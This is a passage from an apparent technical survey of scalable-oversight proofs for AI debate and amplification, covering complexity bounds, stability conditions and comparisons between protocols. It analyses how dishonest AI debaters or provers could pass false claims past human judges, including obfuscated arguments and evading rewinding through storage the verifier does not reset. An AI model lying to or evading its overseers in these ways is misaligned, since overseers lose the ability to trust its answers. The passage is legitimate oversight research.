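Different people may give different answers to the same question. In the stochastic version of the protocol, each answer is therefore a random draw: the judge asks a randomly chosen person, and O(z) is "yes" with some fixed probability. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over T steps, so the theorem needs a condition on M. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

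sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

In words, if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ.

Suppose that for each of 1,000 studies on caffeine and learning, M asks one random person whether the study is sound, and then returns one of the 1,000 answers at random. Its chance of returning "yes" is the average of the 1,000 probabilities, so K is essentially 1. Now suppose M instead reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If nobody would call any study sound, it never reports "odd". If each probability rises from 0 to 0.001, it reports "odd" 43 per cent of the time, an increase more than 400 times as large as the change in each probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras justify the condition by saying that a computation this fragile has little meaning even with real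 human data.

The protocol runs through M one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may object to p̂. The debate then stops, and the judge asks many people the disputed question and rejects Alice's claim if p̂ is too far from the share who answer "yes".
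5. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

The sum in item 2 is uniformly random as long as at least one player chooses honestly. Alice therefore cannot steer the chance events, which she could do in the 2018 version.

For the proof, suppose that the true answer is "no", so M outputs "yes" with probability below 1/3. Set d = 150K, rounded up. If Alice misstates a probability by 3/(4d) or more, Bob will almost certainly object and the judge will almost certainly agree with him. If she always stays below that, her numbers describe some other oracle O′ that is within 1/d of the real one, and the Lipschitz condition says that M with O′ behaves almost as it does with O. That adds at most K/d, or 1/150. Sampling errors by Bob and the judge add at most 1/25 and 1/50, and

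1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

A false claim therefore wins at most 40 per cent of the time. By a similar argument, a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap. With 101 repetitions, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

In the table, S is the memory that M uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The table includes the bisection protocol from the previous section for comparison. In every row, the dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

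| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Stochastic | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The O notation hides some very large constants. When Bob objects, the judge draws 192d² ln 100 samples. In the caffeine example d is about 150, so the judge needs about 20 million human answers about one study. An honest debater has to make about 50 million predictions for each of the 1,000 studies. The constants could probably be much smaller, but the judge would still need many samples to detect an error of 1/600. When opinion is evenly divided, a poll needs 90,000 answers just to bring its standard error down to 1/600. The theorem shows that the number of human judgements stops growing with T when K is constant, but not that collecting that many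 is practical. If K grows as fast as √T, even the theoretical advantage disappears.

### The whole argument has to exist

The honest debater must be able to write out every step of an argument that a patient human could have checked from beginning to end, even though the protocol spares the human from reading it all. If the argument has 2^100 steps, the theorem gives the debater no efficient strategy.

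Sometimes Alice also has to propose something, such as a research plan, and then defend it. In the theorems, she can first state a witness w, which M then checks. With a stochastic oracle, this covers MA, the class Barnes and Christiano had given as the limit. But the running times apply when the honest debater already has w, so they don't include the time needed to find a good plan.

Barnes and Christiano argue that this leaves out much of what experts know. An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check. A model that has learned such a skill from data faces the same difficulty. When Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented their results, they left for future work both obfuscated arguments and the possibility that debaters exploit questions that people systematically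 get wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still describes doubly-efficient debate as solving "a more limited class of problems" than prover-estimator debate. In that later protocol, a debater may give probabilities for subclaims it cannot settle.

### What the Lean proof covers

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a Lean proof that the stochastic protocol is correct, meaning that with K-Lipschitz procedures, the honest side wins with the required probability against any opponent. It also bounds how many oracle queries each player makes.

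The proof counts only oracle queries as time, so it doesn't check the judge's reading time or the published theorem's log T factor for simulating M. It also leaves out memory and the published protocol's exchange of random numbers between Alice and Bob. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) includes the code for one step of the debate, in which the protocol itself flips a coin with the probability that Alice stated. A debate that uses an outside source of random numbers is therefore closer to the checked version than one that follows the published protocol.

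The constants differ too, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean ones if in doubt. The Lean version requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, whereas the paper requires it for all inputs. The checked result is therefore slightly stronger in this respect. The project formalises only the stochastic theorem, not the deterministic protocols or the version with a witness.

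Irving called it "a fairly simple theorem" and said the exercise had helped him learn the new version of Lean. The check is still useful, because the paper's proof requires tracking many small error terms by hand over T steps. But Lean cannot check whether people behave like an oracle with fixed probabilities, or whether a model can predict them well enough to play Bob.

### Replacing the second debater with robustness

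Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. The equilibrium argument in the previous section derives the correct verdict from the assumption that each player plays to win, so it doesn't need to assume honesty as well. But that argument doesn't help if training stops far from equilibrium, and in that case a proof that works with one untrusted model would be valuable.

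Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no such proof can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite this result and explain that if the output depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, a verifier with no opponent to point out a false one has to check them all. They therefore look for conditions that rule this case out, and find two.

One condition is that the computation, written as an oracle circuit, is robust. An oracle circuit is a network of logic gates in which some gates query an oracle. The circuit is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. With ε = 0.01, a prover defending a false output has to falsify more than 1 per cent of the answers. A verifier who checks 459 answers at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all the false ones, whether there are ten thousand answers or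 ten million.

The prover must not be able to tailor its answers to the verifier's choice of which ones to check. In the simplest protocol, the prover first argues interactively that the output follows from a list of questions and answers. To finish checking this argument, the verifier needs only a few entries from the list. It gets them from the prover, asks the oracle the same questions, and makes the prover show that the circuit would have asked them. Entries that pass both checks must match the true list. If the output is false, robustness guarantees that any list supporting it differs from the true list in more than a fraction ε of entries, and the interactive argument is designed to detect a difference that large.

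The other condition is that the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks whether F(u) = O(G(u)). Two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so one query is enough.

The table below shows resource requirements without logarithmic factors and security parameters. Here n is the input length, ℓ the number of oracle gates, D the circuit depth, and k the number of levels when some questions depend on earlier answers.

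| Condition | Cheating prover | Oracle queries | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed by the input | unlimited | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| ε-robust, questions depend on answers | unlimited | k/ε | k(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, with cryptography | polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | polynomial time | 1 | n |

It is hard to see how the low-degree condition could apply to human judgement. A database can be extended to a polynomial, but the verifier must then evaluate it at points that match no database entry, and a person has no opinion about such points.

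Robustness looks more natural. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that flips when a few answers change isn't worth much. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes, but it does not always create robustness in their sense. In the contract with 10,000 passages, one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. If five people judge each passage, there are 50,000 answers, and a prover can hide the bad passage by falsifying at most three of them. That is still a tiny fraction, so a verifier who checks answers at random will almost certainly miss the false ones. Cross-examination handles this contract easily because Bob points to the bad passage.

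A majority vote over the whole set of answers does better, but only when the vote isn't close. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 of 99 published papers support a claim, so one false paper can overturn the result. If 66 papers support it, a liar needs 17 false ones. Chen and colleagues define robustness over all inputs, which rules out a plain majority vote because the vote will always be close on some inputs.

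*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that needs robustness only on the input in question. The verifier also does less work because the prover is a model running on a machine the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state, asks for one bit of its argument, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. After reading the circuit once, the verifier needs about n + m + 1/ε steps, where m is the length of the output, and O(1/ε) oracle queries. The honest prover's time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the circuit. The protocol uses no cryptography. Guan, Kalai and colleagues consider this an advantage because recent results found by AI systems, still under review, would undermine some standard hardness assumptions if correct.

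They tested the protocol on circuits with up to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle gates. The oracle was a small image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. With an allowed error of 2^−40, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, but it saved running time only on circuits with more than about seven million gates. If the queries were independent random checks, 76 would be enough only when around 30 per cent of the oracle's answers must be false to produce a false output, so these circuits were very robust. The guarantee fails if the model can write to any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind.

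### How to spot unlimited debaters in a proof

A theorem may implicitly assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, often through a phrase such as "under optimal play" or "Bob then picks the false half". To check, a reader can ask which algorithm makes that choice and how long it takes compared with solving the problem directly. Knowing that the algorithm runs in polynomial time is not enough, because the time may be polynomial in the size of a full argument tree that is exponentially larger than the question.

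If a theorem gives both sides polynomial-time honest strategies that need no witness, and the judge also runs in polynomial time, then anyone could solve the problem in polynomial time by running the two strategies against each other and reading the verdict. So if a theorem covers all of PSPACE, its honest debaters must have more than polynomial time, unless PSPACE is far smaller than almost everyone believes. If the honest debater receives a witness, it is worth checking who is supposed to find it.

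A proof about equilibria requires the honest strategy to be one that the players can choose. The one-line argument in the previous section compares Alice's equilibrium strategy with her honest strategy, A_h. If A_h needs 2^100 steps and the players can choose only networks of a certain size, Alice cannot switch to A_h, so we can't use the comparison to draw conclusions about her payoff.

The number RSA-2048 is a convenient test of whether a proof covers debaters with limited computing power. If Alice claims that it has no factor on either side of X, Bob must decide which side to dispute. A proof that gives him no feasible way to decide assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

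## Proving it for arguments built from uncertain parts

Doubly-efficient debate gives the honest debater a feasible strategy, but that debater has to write out the whole argument. In a recursive debate, Alice only splits a claim into subclaims, the players pick one, and she splits that one again, so the full argument can be far longer than anything the players write. But Bob may know that one subclaim is false without knowing which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) requires Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who can't find the bug in a long program may still have a good idea of where bugs are likely and can ask for tests there.

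The completeness proof in the 2025 preprint has a gap because of how the preprint defines stability, the condition that limits how much an argument may depend on its parts. Correcting the definition and changing the rewards to match it closes the gap.

### The rounds and the rewards

Before the corrected debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule M that combines the answers to q subclaims into an answer to the claim. M could be a majority vote, for example. They also agree on the number of levels d and on a number ρ, which limits how strongly errors in the subclaims may affect the result. The debate then goes as follows:

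1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability p that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" with probability p and pays Alice 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims. Together they form a joint distribution, in which some answers may depend on others.
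4. The protocol draws a full set of answers z from Bob's distribution and applies M. With k levels left, Alice receives ρ^(−k) · a · (M(z) − p), where M(z) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players return to item 2 with that subclaim and Bob's overall probability for it.
6. When no levels are left, Alice names a direction once more, the judge answers the remaining claim, and Alice receives a times the difference between the judge's answer (1 or 0) and p.

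Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next, and a human is needed only at the end. At that point Alice must produce the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so her evidence can't depend on how the players reached that claim.

Here Alice chooses where to go next, because she claims to know where Bob is wrong. In older recursive protocols, Bob made that choice.

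### Why Bob doesn't have to find the factor

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She divides the range up to its square root into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither player knows which.

Bob has run a primality test, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0. For the subclaims, he uses a distribution in which exactly one interval, chosen uniformly at random, contains a factor, so each subclaim ("no factor here") has probability 0.99. M accepts the main claim only if all 100 subclaims are true, which never happens under Bob's distribution. His estimates are therefore consistent, and Alice gains nothing from the comparison in item 4.

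She can still pick an interval and say that 0.99 is too low. Measured against the truth, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If she says 0.99 is too high, her average gain is also zero. When she splits the interval into 100 smaller ones, Bob's figure for each becomes 0.9999. He can carry on like this without ever finding the factor.

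The result is different if Alice made the number herself by multiplying two primes. She can then follow the factor down to the final round, where Bob's estimate is almost entirely wrong, and collect the largest reward. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the protocol to a wider audience. A reader asked there what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theory assumes similar players, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a very different or stronger model, he expects arguments that Bob cannot defend against. The theorem builds in this assumption by letting Bob's strategy call Alice's as many times as its size limit allows.

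### What an honest Alice can earn

Bob can also be the dishonest one. If Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a low probability, she needs to be able to profit from his error. Stability ensures that she can. M is ρ-stable if the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated.

When five subclaims are all true, overturning their majority vote takes at least three simultaneous errors. The expected number of errors is at most 5ε, so the probability of three or more is at most 5ε/3, and ρ = 5/3. If the claim instead requires all five subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ = 5.

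An honest Alice always says correctly whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 0.4, an error of 0.6. In the five-way vote, his subclaim estimates can be consistent with this only if at least one of them is off by at least 0.36, because 0.36 × 5/3 = 0.6. Alice then gains nothing in this round, but an error of at least 0.36 carries into the next round, where the stakes are 5/3 times as high, so Bob's loss is delayed but not reduced.

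In general, let e_k be Bob's error on the current claim with k levels left. Alice's expected reward in that round is at least ρ^(−k)(e_k − ρe_(k−1)), and she receives e_0 from the final comparison with the judge. When these are added up, everything cancels except the error at the top:

Σ ρ^(−k)(e_k − ρe_(k−1)) + e_0 = ρ^(−d) e_d,

where k runs from 1 to d. The opening payment is worth (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) on average. Since ρ is at least 1, Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in total, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This is the completeness half of the theorem.

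The theorem requires the honest Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim in her decomposition, a demanding condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. The protocol allows Bob to be uncertain about the parts of an argument, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply if Alice is only 90 per cent sure of them.

### Why a good enough Bob exists

The soundness half needs neither stability nor provability. Suppose that Alice answers a fraction s of the questions correctly, using any strategy she likes. Then there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

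s/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The tolerance η can be any positive number, but a smaller η requires a larger circuit for Bob's strategy. The circuit has size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may call Alice's strategy. If Alice is always wrong, she earns at most η. So η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or she could earn as much by lying as by being honest.

The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test receives a question, Bob's estimates and one set of answers to the subclaims, which are either the true answers or a random draw from Bob's distribution. If the test's average score differs by less than δ between the two cases, the test doesn't distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth, and Bob passes. Bob has to pass every test that takes only a small computation with a few calls to Alice.

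That limits how much she can gain, because her choice of subclaim and the direction she names for it together form such a test. If she could gain more than δ by saying that Bob's estimates were too low, this test would distinguish them from the truth. A similar test covers the comparison between M(z) and p, so she gains at most 2δ per round. Setting δ = η/(2d + 1) keeps her total gain, including the opening payment, within the bound.

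It remains to show that a small circuit can pass all the tests. The proof builds one by online gradient descent, a method for improving a sequence of guesses when an opponent may choose the loss after seeing each guess:

1. Start with estimates that make all 2^q patterns of answers equally likely for every question.
2. Look for a test that separates the estimates from the truth by δ or more.
3. If there is one, shift the estimates a little in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again.
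4. Stop when no such test is left.

A standard regret bound shows that this must end. After T corrections, the average loss can exceed the loss of any fixed guess by at most 3√(2^q/T). One fixed guess, the truth, has zero loss. Every correction, on the other hand, starts from a loss of at least δ. Hence δ ≤ 3√(2^q/T), and

T ≤ 9 · 2^q/δ².

With five subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is at most 2.88 million corrections. The limit doesn't depend on the number of questions or the number of parameters Alice has. Bob computes his estimates for a new question by replaying the list of corrections, calling Alice wherever a test requires it.

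Nobody can run this construction, because item 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, averaged over all the questions, and finding the true answers may take exponential time. The algorithm only shows that a Bob of a certain size exists. A training run has to find him from the rewards alone. Bob also depends on Alice, since his circuit consists of calls to her strategy, which is why the theorem leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first.

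The bound is also very loose for small problems. With five subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 5/3, an honest Alice earns at least (3/5)⁴, or about 0.13. With η = 0.05, the formula gives about 590 million gates per bit of the question, ignoring the constant hidden in the O notation, although the tree has only 125 final claims. The theorem is interesting only for trees much too large to search. Their width must stay small, because with 99 subclaims per level the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89. A real Bob may need far fewer gates, but the proof doesn't show that.

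### The gap in the 2025 proof

In their 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by conditional probabilities, but the completeness proof needs marginal ones. The marginal probability of an answer is its overall probability, while the conditional probability is its probability given the earlier answers.

Suppose again that five subclaims are true, but Bob's distribution assigns probability 0.98 to all five being true and 0.02 to all five being false. Each marginal probability is 0.98, only 0.02 away from the truth. But the errors always occur together, so the majority is also wrong with probability 0.02.

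The old definition covered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever the earlier answers were, so it left out distributions like this one, where one false answer makes all the later ones false. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.02, the majority is wrong only about 8 times in 100,000. A vote then seems to shrink errors, so the preprint could require ρ to be below 1, and its main theorem used ρ = 1/2. For errors of 0.02 in the subclaims, the proof therefore assumed an error of less than 0.01 in the result. But Bob can choose the distribution with coinciding errors. In 98 per cent of draws, Alice then finds no conditional probability more than 0.02 from the truth, while the majority is off by twice what the proof allowed.

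The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities and allows any correlation. All the subanswers may therefore be wrong at the same time, so ρ is at least 1 for every rule whose answer can change. Errors can now grow from one level to the next, and the rewards grow at the same rate to compensate. In the 2025 preprint, the rewards grow by a factor of 8/ε per level, which is 80 for ε = 0.1. The bound on the size of Bob's circuit rises from a factor of 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), because a test may have to add up as many as 2^q entries of his distribution to find one marginal probability.

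Brown-Cohen and Irving use the old definition in their post. In their example of a stable argument, someone who gives each subclaim a 90 per cent probability should give the main claim, say, 95 per cent. The corrected definition can never guarantee such an improvement, and for a unanimous five-way vote it guarantees 83 per cent.

The change also affects the method the 2025 papers proposed for producing stable arguments. The method is to collect several independent pieces of evidence for every human judgement and take a majority vote, following von Neumann's way of building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims to be true, so that ρ = 10. If three pieces of evidence vote on each subclaim, a liar has to falsify two of the three to overturn that subclaim, and ρ for the whole argument rises to 10 × 3/2 = 15. By the corrected measure, voting has made the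 argument less stable. Independent evidence may still make coinciding errors rare in practice, but someone has to establish that it is independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their protocol does not check this.

### Letting Bob object to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, later found a simpler protocol. They noticed that stability is equivalent to a quantity from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Suppose that Alice has answered all q subclaims. A set B of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to everything in B reverses the output of M. The fractional block sensitivity of M at her answers is the solution of a linear program:

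maximise Σ_B w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The solution measures how thinly a liar can spread false answers over the subclaims. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimum, and in this case the dual is

minimise Σ_i t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights t_i of its members add up to at least 1.

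Bob can use the dual to choose what to check. Suppose a claim about a drug counts as established if a large trial and at least two of three smaller studies support it. Alice says all four do. The claim is false only if she is lying about the trial or about at least two of the smaller studies. The best weights are 1 for the trial and 1/2 for each smaller study, which add up to 2.5. Bob divides each weight by this total to get the probability of checking that study, which is 40 per cent for the trial and 20 per cent for each smaller study. If the claim is false, he finds a false answer at least 40 per cent of the time, whichever answers are false. If he chose among the four uniformly at random and Alice had lied only about the trial, he would catch the lie only 25 per cent of the time.

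The link to stability follows in one step. Let ρ be the sum of the weights t_i. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected total weight of the wrong answers is at most ρε. The wrong answers can reverse the result only if their total weight is at least 1, so this happens with probability at most ρε.

The protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If M does not turn these answers into the one she is defending, she loses.
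3. Bob solves the linear program. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, he objects that the decomposition is too sensitive, and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees.

Bob can prove that his objection is justified by listing blocks whose weights w_B add up to more than ρ.

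Suppose Alice's answer is false. If she had answered every subclaim correctly, M would have given the opposite result, so her false answers form a sensitive block. Their weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, Bob has caught her with probability at least ρ^(−d). With O(ρ^d log n) repetitions, the chance of missing the lie falls below one over a polynomial in n. An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer every subclaim and her decomposition stays within the limit.

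Bob only has to understand how the result depends on Alice's answers; he doesn't have to know or estimate which of them are wrong. This may still be difficult, because the linear program has one constraint for every sensitive block, and q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks. Symmetry gives the solution immediately for a majority vote, but Bob may have no feasible way to compute it for a complicated rule over 99 subclaims.

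The condition is closely related to robustness in Chen and colleagues' work on a single prover. An ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, and Bob can give every answer the same weight. But Chen and colleagues need the whole circuit fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decompose the problem as she goes.

### A majority vote over 99 studies

In the vote over 99 published studies, a liar who says that 66 support the claim must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of zero, so

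ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9.

He picks one of the 66 at random and finds a false answer at least 26 per cent of the time. If Alice says only 50 studies support the claim, each needs a weight of 1, and ρ = 50.

Now suppose there are three levels, where 99 checks decide whether each study is sound and 99 further checks decide each of those. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final claims. The table assumes the vote has the same margin everywhere.

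| Answers in favour | ρ | ρ³ | Debates needed to catch a lie with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 3.9 | 58.5 | 268 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |

With 66 studies in favour, 268 people each judge one final claim, while an exhaustive check would take nearly a million judgements. With 50 in favour, the protocol saves little compared with the exhaustive check. If the agreed limit is 4, an honest Alice can't use the close vote, even if exactly 50 studies do support the claim, so she loses unless she finds a different argument.

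Honest Alice has to win all 268 debates, so even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly rejects one true final claim in a hundred, she loses at least one debate 93 per cent of the time. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, because it treats the judge's answers as the truth.

### Why nobody can do much better with a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d is close to the best possible. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, can talk to Alice without limit and can ask the human oracle m questions. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any such checker, some alternative set of human answers reverses the correct result but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

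The reason is that some sensitive block receives few of the m questions, so if the human answers differ only within that block, the checker usually won't notice. In the three-level example with 66 votes in favour, a liar needs false answers to only 17³ = 4,913 of the 66³ = 287,496 final claims behind her votes, or one in 58.5.

It follows that a checker with an error rate of at most ε needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

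questions. For an error rate of 10 per cent, that is at least 47 in the example. The protocol reaches the same error rate with 134 debates, and each debate uses one judgement.

Cross-examination is consistent with the lower bound, even though it needs only one human judgement. Bob first has to predict the human answer to every final claim, and the bound counts each prediction as a question to the oracle. In the example, he could need as many as 970,299 predictions.

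The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box, so the alternative answers can be anything, including answers no real person would give. A Bob who knows that small studies by a certain group are usually unreliable could check those first, but the theorem does not cover this case. It also assumes that every final claim involves a different question. If 99 final claims all involve the same question, one answer settles all of them.

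Li and colleagues conclude that any protocol for a wider class of problems cannot treat human judgement as a black box. The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids treating ordinary computation as a black box, but they consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement. Some weaker assumption about people might still help.

### How the two protocols compare

Both protocols require an Alice who can answer all her subclaims and whose argument is stable. They differ in what they require of Bob and in the scope of their guarantees.

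| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional-block-sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob needs | estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth | the solution of a linear program |
| Does Bob's strategy depend on Alice's? | yes | no |
| Guarantee against false answers | on average over questions | for every question |
| If the argument is too sensitive | Alice has no guaranteed payoff | Alice loses |
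| Main cost | a Bob of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) | O(ρ^d log n) debates |

The difference between average-case and worst-case guarantees matters most when errors are rare. If Alice lies about one question in a million, her average payoff hardly changes, so the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate gives almost no guarantee about that question. In the other protocol, Bob is as likely to catch her on that question as on any other. His strategy is also known in advance, whereas the estimator exists only as the output of an algorithm that nobody can run. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both players in Bob's protocol once the debates are repeated often enough, which is a stronger property than the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate.

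Neither protocol rewards honesty strongly in a single debate. With 66 of 99 votes in favour at three levels, a lying Alice can win up to 98.3 per cent of individual debates under the newer protocol. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ⁴, or about 1/227, out of a maximum of 1. A debate with a small ρ and few levels gives a much clearer signal.

For most purposes, the newer protocol looks like the better starting point for a proof. Prover-estimator debate may still have an advantage in practice if Bob can learn good estimates, because it then makes use of his knowledge of the subject. Bob in the newer protocol would sample the 66 studies the same way even if he knew nothing about them.

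### Does stability leave out the hard cases?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The stability condition seemed very strong to Barnes because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This excluded every argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Barnes also thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020.

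Jacob Pfau of UK AISI, who did not co-write the post, asked why the result should not count for more. He thought that if obfuscation threatens only completeness, most people who knew about the problem should change their minds considerably. Barnes answered that completeness had been the problem all along. The hard part, on this view, is accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, since it is easy to be safe from obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one.

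Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said his team hoped to run more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect the problem. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

This exchange took place in 2025 and concerned the old definition, with ρ below 1. The corrected definition no longer excludes arguments whose errors accumulate. If a claim needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. But then ρ^d equals q^d, the size of the whole tree, so a debate is no more efficient than checking everything. Barnes's objection is therefore now about how much work a debate takes, and the lower bound confirms it for black-box judgement.

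The number of debates required isn't always prohibitive. Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that the important thing is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying. The primality test for RSA-2048 takes about two thousand squarings, all of which have to be correct. As a tree of pairs, this proof has 11 levels with ρ = 2, so it needs ρ^d, or about 2,000, debates, which is feasible. Alice's false argument about intervals needs around 1,024 levels if she halves the range each time, and 2^1024 debates are infeasible. A limit on the number of levels would allow the honest proof and exclude the false one, but it would also exclude a long honest argument in which every step matters.

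Irving added that provability is essential. Without it, someone could rewrite a problem as a polynomial over a finite field and obtain any amount of supporting evidence, but no debater would know whether that evidence was correct. The requirement also excludes cases like Christiano's example, mentioned by Barnes, of a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may know what a sentence means but have no compact argument for it that a person could follow.

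Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters usually have a compact and stable argument. Pfau suggested testing the second possibility with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

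The other way forward is a protocol that separates arguments where the debaters would know where to look for a flaw from arguments where they would not. They would know in the primality test, because they can check any step they like, but not in the intervals example. Neither protocol makes this distinction. In fractional-block-sensitivity debate, Bob objects to any decomposition above the limit, including one whose flaws he could have found at once.

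## Bounding errors when a model is repeatedly amplified and retrained

Unlike debate, iterated amplification has no opponent to find mistakes. The next model learns from the combined answers to the parts of a question, so it can learn a mistake made in answering any part. A proof that amplification converges has to limit how fast such mistakes build up.

### The training loop

If the human expert H had to work through every training question with the current model X, training would take far too much human time. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate the expert. Four processes run in parallel:

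1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H asks and concludes.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the answers from item 3 directly, without subquestions.

H′ has to keep learning, because X's subanswers change as X improves. X is trained only on final answers, so it may solve problems quite differently from how H splits them.

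The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one task, X receives a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and must find σᵏ(x), the result of applying σ to an element x k times. To find σ¹³(x), the program queries X for σ⁶(x), queries it again for σ⁶ of the result, and then applies σ once. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Training took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting.

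Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

### When imitation is perfect

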